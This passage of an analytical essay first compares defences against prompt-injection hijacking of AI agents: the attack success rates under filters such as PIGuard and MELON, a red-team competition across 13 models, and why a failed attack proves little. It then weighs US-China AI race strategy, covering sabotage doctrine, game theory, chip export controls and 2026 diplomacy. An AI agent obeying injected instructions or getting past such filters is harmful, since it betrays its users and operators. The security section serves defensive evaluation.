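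|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (wording) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting achieved almost nothing here. PIGuard made the attacker work three and a half times as hard and stopped 29% of the attacks entirely, but the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Needing 46 automated attempts might deter a prankster, but it would hardly deter someone who wants a company's correspondence. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. OpenAI faces a similar trade-off. It says in its GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more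 potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards, and concedes that they get in the way of some harmless users.

Some designs instead take the choice away from the attacker. An agent can settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so a hidden instruction comes too late to add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it knows what to do about it. Still, these designs close off a route of attack, which makes Schneier and Raghavan's claim that every proposed solution opens a new way in look too sweeping.

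### What a failed attack proves

As in a wargame, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one. A failed attack proves only that this attacker didn't find a way in with the number of tries it had. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. But Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how often an attack designed to get past those safeguards would succeed. Even for attacks of the kind tested, the true success rate may be above zero. If the attempts were independent, one could be 95% confident that it was below about 0.3%. However, they came in groups of ten, one group for each of 110 test environments, and if the attempts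 in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is nearer 3%.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, explains why a mathematical guarantee that a defence will hold is a distant hope for language models. Researchers working on image classifiers usually allowed the attacker only tiny changes to each pixel, and a program could search efficiently for the most damaging ones. But someone attacking a language model can type anything. Deciding whether an attack has succeeded also takes judgement, which testers often leave to another language model that may itself be fooled. Rando and colleagues fear another decade without meaningful progress, but they mention the opposing view that layers of imperfect protection could make failures acceptably rare.

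If that view is right, it matters a great deal how rare failures are, and red teams can help measure that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, analysed a Gray Swan competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising after so many attempts and doesn't help anyone choose between them. But their failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but rarely the reverse, which suggests that the differences were not just luck. A buyer can use such a ranking if it is recent, but the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus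 5 stopped holding once Gray Swan trained a better attacker.

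## What does it change in reasoning about an AI race?

Nobody can rerun a race between states 200 times to see how the other side responds, so anyone planning for an AI race has to guess what the rival will do. The easiest guess is that the rival will carry on as before. On that assumption, the obvious plan is to gain a lead and then use it.

### The decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for such a plan in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people.

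He wanted the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead of China, so that they could use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

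Aschenbrenner expected China to compete. He thought it could build power stations faster than America, make adequate chips of its own and steal the algorithms, or even a finished model, from badly guarded American laboratories. His argument is weakest in its last step, where China accepts the deal because it knows it can't win. A government that expects to lose for good has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this in a footnote about "a big incentive to try to disable" the rival's computing clusters. He hoped the deal would prevent such an attack, but for that to work, China would have to trust an all-powerful winner to keep its word.

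Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that advocates of racing often treat as one: that the United States could build an AI that gives it lasting dominance, and that trying to build it is America's best bet. The second follows from the first only if other countries don't react, and Mateusz points out that they do. It is hard to find anyone who applies the saying itself to the AI race, but Mateusz's point is the same idea. The Soviet Union answered the American atomic bomb with its own, ending a monopoly that had lasted only four years (Drexel, 2026, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*).

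Drexel wrote in June 2026 that Chinese laboratories tended to trail American ones by "just months", and the gap was still only months at the end of the year. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence, unless the advantage is immediately decisive. Aschenbrenner thought it could be, because AI that improves itself might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The narrow gap doesn't refute his view, but it does mean that the two-year margin he wanted for safety doesn't exist.

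### Sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centre their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on the rival's reaction. They expect a great power to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a rival permanent dominance, perhaps by corrupting the AI's training through a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. If every state expects this, none should dare to pursue such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

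The critics' best reply is that the saboteur also faces an opponent who reacts. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States could harden its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. In 2018 it declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. AI also improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to strike.

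RAND also objects that a state threatened with sabotage may as well carry on with its AI programme, because it would lose the programme by stopping anyway and might escape sabotage if it continues. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because it can push a rival towards less dangerous methods and makes the rival spend money on protection. They also think the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and that AI systems doing all the research themselves would probably need months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene.

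The two losses aren't equal, because sabotage could start a war. A state that stops under an agreement also gains something, because its rival stops too. But a threat of sabotage doesn't create that agreement, so the objection still counts against MAIM in its simplest form.

As with the guard and the raiders, much depends on how well each side can see the other and how quickly it can act. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more persuasive about the danger of a bid for dominance than about the stability of the threats meant to prevent one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists visibility and the ability to sabotage as conditions for stability, and neither is certain. Mazarr proposes that both states promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would be pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival would take heavy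 protection as a sign of a coming bid for dominance. There is little evidence to settle how a government would interpret such protection.

### Two race games

Two small games show why the rival's choice matters but isn't all that matters. In each, both sides choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives one side's scores, where higher is better, and the rival's scores are the same with the roles swapped.

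| Game | This side's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| First | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Second | Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Second | Race | 3 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best response to anything the rival does, because it gives 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each.

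The second game swaps the two highest scores, so joint restraint is now better than racing alone. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but no longer to one that shows restraint. Suppose the rival restrains with probability q. Restraint then gives an average of 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and racing gives 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so restraint is better if q is above one half. Two governments that both prefer joint restraint can still end up racing if each thinks the other's probability of restraint is below one half.

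The games differ only in whether winning alone is better than both sides holding back. Someone who expects superintelligence to obey its owner and make the owner dominant will probably choose the first game to describe the race. Someone who thinks a hurried winner is likely to lose control of the AI will choose the second game. Mateusz quotes a darker view, in which AI development is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either one finishes. If every outcome except joint restraint is a disaster, restraint can never leave a country worse off, even if its rival races.

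"The enemy gets a vote" is a reason to think about the rival's choice, but all these games already include that choice, so the saying doesn't help a planner decide which game matches the real race. That depends on the scores, which depend on how controllable and how decisive superintelligence would be, and on what each government wants. Planners can use a wargame to explore how people react to a given set of scores, but not to show that the scores are right.

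### Chip export controls

American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, are the best available test of how China reacts. The main controls date from October 2022. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they will largely fail to slow China's progress. Enforcement has gaps, and a grey market supplies Chinese buyers through third countries. Chinese developers have also adapted their algorithms to do more with fewer chips. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

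Others say the controls provoked China into making its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a version of this argument. Castro (2026) writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency.

The usual reply is that China had already decided to make its own chips. According to *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Beijing announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry in 2014 and made replacing foreign chips a goal of its industrial plan in 2015. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, another Washington research institute, cites the same history. These dates refute the claim that the 2022 controls gave China the idea, but they don't show that the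 controls didn't change its pace. CSIS itself says that China "doubled down" after earlier American sanctions on ZTE and Huawei. Comparing chips with industries in the 2015 plan that Washington didn't restrict would give better evidence.

Without the export controls, China would still have wanted its own chips, and its engineers would still have looked for more efficient algorithms, as American engineers do even though they have plenty of chips. The controls clearly caused the smuggling, because the chips would otherwise have been legal to buy. They probably also made Beijing more determined to replace American chips, though nobody knows by how much.

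Loosening the controls didn't end China's drive for self-reliance either. FDD reports that when the Trump administration allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, Chinese officials issued guidance against depending on it. This fits the view that China had decided on self-reliance long ago. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a customer whose supplier has cut it off once will look for another.

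A policy can cause a reaction and still be worth having. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington approved the chip sales then under discussion, only about twice as much. A planner who ignored smuggling would therefore badly overestimate the benefit of export controls on chips, but it would also be wrong to dismiss the controls because of smuggling.

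These are projections, and extra computing power doesn't translate directly into better models. Still, Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who called limited computing resources "the most severe problem" in May 2025. The controls seem to have slowed China without leaving it far behind.

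American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. Trump scrapped President Biden's broadest chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. By November 2026 his administration was tightening the limits again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad. To stop this, the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper range in the third quarter, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it has since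 stopped shipping them.

Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, compares enforcement to whack-a-mole, because new front companies appear faster than officials can ban the old ones. China can also respond outside the chip trade. Chung describes a deal in which Washington suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, and China suspended its own export controls on rare earths, which AI hardware needs. A planner who had thought only about chips would not have anticipated this. The administration was, however, preparing for some response to the November rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

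### "China will not stop, so we cannot"

This argument assumes that China will race whatever the United States does. If that is true, the conclusion follows in both games, because racing gives the United States a payoff of 2 and restraint gives it 1. "The enemy gets a vote" is a reason to doubt the assumption, because China may be racing partly in response to the United States, or may start to.

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Mateusz cites a journalist's finding that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking such AI to gain a decisive advantage, and warns that the programme could trigger the race it was meant to win. In Astral Codex Ten's view, China's strategy is to stay a year or two behind on models and get ahead by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. If so, China is competing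 hard to apply AI rather than to build the most advanced models first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China and benefit from it. That is a reason to ask for evidence of a race, though it doesn't make the idea false.

China would not necessarily stop if America did, and might use the time to catch up. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. America's better choice depends on how likely China is to copy it. Suppose China sees what America does and copies it with probability r, and otherwise does the opposite. In the first game, restraint gives America an average of 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, and racing gives 2r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 2r. Restraint is better if r is above three quarters. In the second game, the threshold is one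 half.

So restraint can be the better choice even in the first game, if the rival is responsive enough. But a rival that played that game only once would have no reason to copy restraint, because it could race and get 4. It has a reason if the game is repeated and cheating in one round would end the other side's restraint in later rounds, which can happen only if the other side can detect the cheating.

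Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that two governments that trust each other so little could easily check each other's compliance. Some of the verification technology may be introduced for other reasons, though. Chatham House describes a bill in Congress that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but Astral Codex Ten points out that tracking chips would also help to monitor a pause.

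Most proposals for restraint also fall far short of a halt. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main American safety bills of 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. Together they would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. A loss that small is no reason to skip safety tests, even if China never slows down.

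### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held a dialogue on AI in September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the White House summit that month, while Trump resisted curbs. China's account of the meeting said that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

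They met again in Shenzhen in November, the same week that the US tightened its chip rules. Trump again rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

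The agreement does little to slow a race, because it covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast anyone builds it. It would also be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine proposed. Xi's calls for safeguards are weak evidence that China would restrain itself, because the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows down. Still, the talks are some evidence that China's position can be influenced, and they give both governments a place to discuss inspections if they ever want them.

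### Is the rival an enemy?

The raiders gain whatever the guard loses. The United States and China also compete for power, but both would suffer if an AI escaped human control or helped terrorists make a biological weapon. Mazarr suggests that cooperation begin with these shared dangers. Drexel points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while still building up their own.

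This changes what a planner should let the other side see. The guard has to hide how the coin landed, because the raiders would use the information against him. In the second race game, each side does better if its rival can see that it is holding back, because the rival's best response is to hold back too. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which America deliberately makes its progress hard for "the enemy" to judge, although they call it risky. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible to each other. Secrecy makes sense if the two states' interests are completely opposed, but if they are playing the second game, it could lead both into a race that neither wants.
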